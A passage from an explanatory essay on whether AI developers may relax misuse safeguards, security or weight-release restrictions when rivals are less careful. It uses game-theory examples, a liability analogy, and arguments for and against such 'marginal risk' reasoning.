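Suppose two developers each stop 90% of attempts, and each underestimates the other by ten percentage points. Both follow a rule of staying two points above the other. The first developer thinks the second stops only 80%, so it drops to 82%. The second sees that as 72% and drops to 74%. The first then moves to 66% and the second to 58%. At every step, each developer believed it was the more careful of the two, and neither intended to start a race. Accurate information about each other's safeguards would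 have prevented the first drop.

Competition can produce the same result even if no developer makes a mistake. In the table below, strict safeguards lower a developer's payoff by three units, and misuse lowers each developer's payoff by four units if either model is unprotected. Each entry shows the payoff for the developer making the choice.

| | Rival is strict | Rival has relaxed |
|---|---|---|
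| **Developer stays strict** | −3 | −7 |
| **Developer relaxes** | −4 | −4 |

The developer does better by matching its rival, staying strict if the rival is strict and relaxing if the rival has relaxed. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both players prefer to cooperate, but only if each trusts the other to do so. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions suits this situation because it gives a careful rival a reason to stay careful.

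Now suppose most of the harm from misuse falls on the public, so each developer loses only two units from it instead of four. Relaxing then gives a developer −2 whatever its rival does, whereas staying strict gives it −3 or −5. Trust won't help, since each developer would relax even if it were certain the other would stay strict. Only an outside rule, or liability that makes developers pay for more of the harm, would change their choice.

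Real developers may be in either situation, depending on the harm. A company has more reason to cooperate if it expects a catastrophe that would destroy its business or kill its staff than if it expects a series of frauds against strangers.

### Can everyone be excused?

In other industries, it would be strange for a company to defend weaker safety measures by pointing to a worse competitor. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because another airline had killed more passengers. They acknowledge that biologists sometimes reason this way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk compared with work on a new pathogen. But those laboratories operate under strict oversight, so no laboratory decides for itself whether this argument justifies its work.

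A legal analogy shows what goes wrong when everyone uses the argument. A worker is employed by five asbestos mining companies in turn. None of them provides protection, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can correctly argue that the worker would have become ill even if it had taken precautions, because the other four did not. If the law held a company responsible only for harm that its precautions would have prevented, none of the five would be responsible, but some courts would hold each of them liable anyway.

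AI developers could end up in the same position if two equally capable models both lacked safeguards. Each company could correctly say that attackers would otherwise have used the other's model. But if both companies had kept their safeguards, attackers would have had neither model.

One reply is that only the second company to relax can honestly use the excuse, since the first relaxed while its rival was still strict. That is true if the clause applies only after a rival has acted, as OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation implies. But Anthropic's former clause also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. Under a rule like that, two companies could each relax because they expected the other to, and it might be impossible to blame either for going first.

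Relaxing safeguards could also increase a developer's legal exposure. A developer that recognised a risk, added safeguards and then removed them would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Williams and colleagues present this as a real possibility, not a settled legal conclusion.

Some critics reject judging a dangerous project by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other projects already pose. They accept that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not for endangering other people's lives. They also argue that this approach assumes the other dangerous projects will continue, when the companies behind them could agree to stop.

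Defenders reply that this misdescribes why careful people work at AI companies. Those people generally think their work improves the chance of a good outcome, for example by making a safer company more influential, rather than that it is acceptable because it adds only a little danger. This may be true of some people, but the critics mainly object to using marginal risk in policies. Even a company that contributes nothing to safety can use a written rule.

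### The case for relaxing

None of these objections shows that a developer should keep every safeguard forever. Suppose a filter turns away 20 would-be attackers a month and, by mistake, 5,000 legitimate researchers. After a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model, 19 of the 20 attackers get the same help from that model. The filter now keeps only one attacker a month from getting help, while still refusing 5,000 researchers. The developer should probably loosen the filter if the attackers are after help with petty fraud, but stopping one attacker might still justify the refusals if they are trying to build a biological weapon.

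A developer that spends money on a safeguard that prevents nothing also has less to spend on one that works. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing those models need. The monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour by the models themselves, so it would be just as useful if a rival were careless. But a developer might reasonably pay for it by cutting a filter that attackers can avoid by downloading another model.

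The case for relaxing safeguards is probably strongest for those that protect against theft. If anyone can download a better model, few attackers will bother stealing a worse one. The developer can test the open model directly, and nobody can withdraw it later. The stolen model could still have strengths that complement the open one's, and its weights might reveal training methods or help thieves attack related models. Even so, the argument requires less guesswork for theft than for misuse by customers, which helps explain why the EU code allows the comparison for security.

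A developer that relaxes its safeguards should also be ready to restore them. If the rival is a closed service and later improves its safeguards, attackers will move to whichever model is still unprotected. OpenAI's published conditions don't require it to restore its own safeguards when that happens. A developer of a closed model could easily add such a condition, but a developer that responded to a rival by publishing its weights could not undo that decision.

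A comparison of risks also leaves out the benefits of publishing a model. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, which Williams and colleagues quote, allows lower security if the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it, which can help them find ways to make later systems safer. A widely available model can also show the public and governments what AI can do before more dangerous systems arrive.

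These benefits could justify a release that adds some risk, and a release with no benefits could be pointless even if it adds none. So a developer that shows only that its rival is worse has not made a case for publishing.

The benefits of releasing a model may be large but impossible to measure. Suppose that publishing a model would lead to 1,000 expected deaths from misuse, and that the resulting safety research might help prevent a later disaster that would kill a billion people. The release would prevent more expected deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of that disaster by more than one in a million. No experiment could detect a change that small, and a release that sped up dangerous AI research could just as easily raise the chance by the same amount. People can therefore use this argument to justify or reject almost any release, depending on whether they are confident that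 it lowers or raises the risk.

Developers could get some of the benefits of an open release at less risk by giving outside researchers deeper access to closed models, including versions without safeguards. The more access researchers already have, the less an open release adds for them. A developer that subtracts what attackers could do anyway from a release's risks should therefore also subtract what researchers could do anyway from its benefits.
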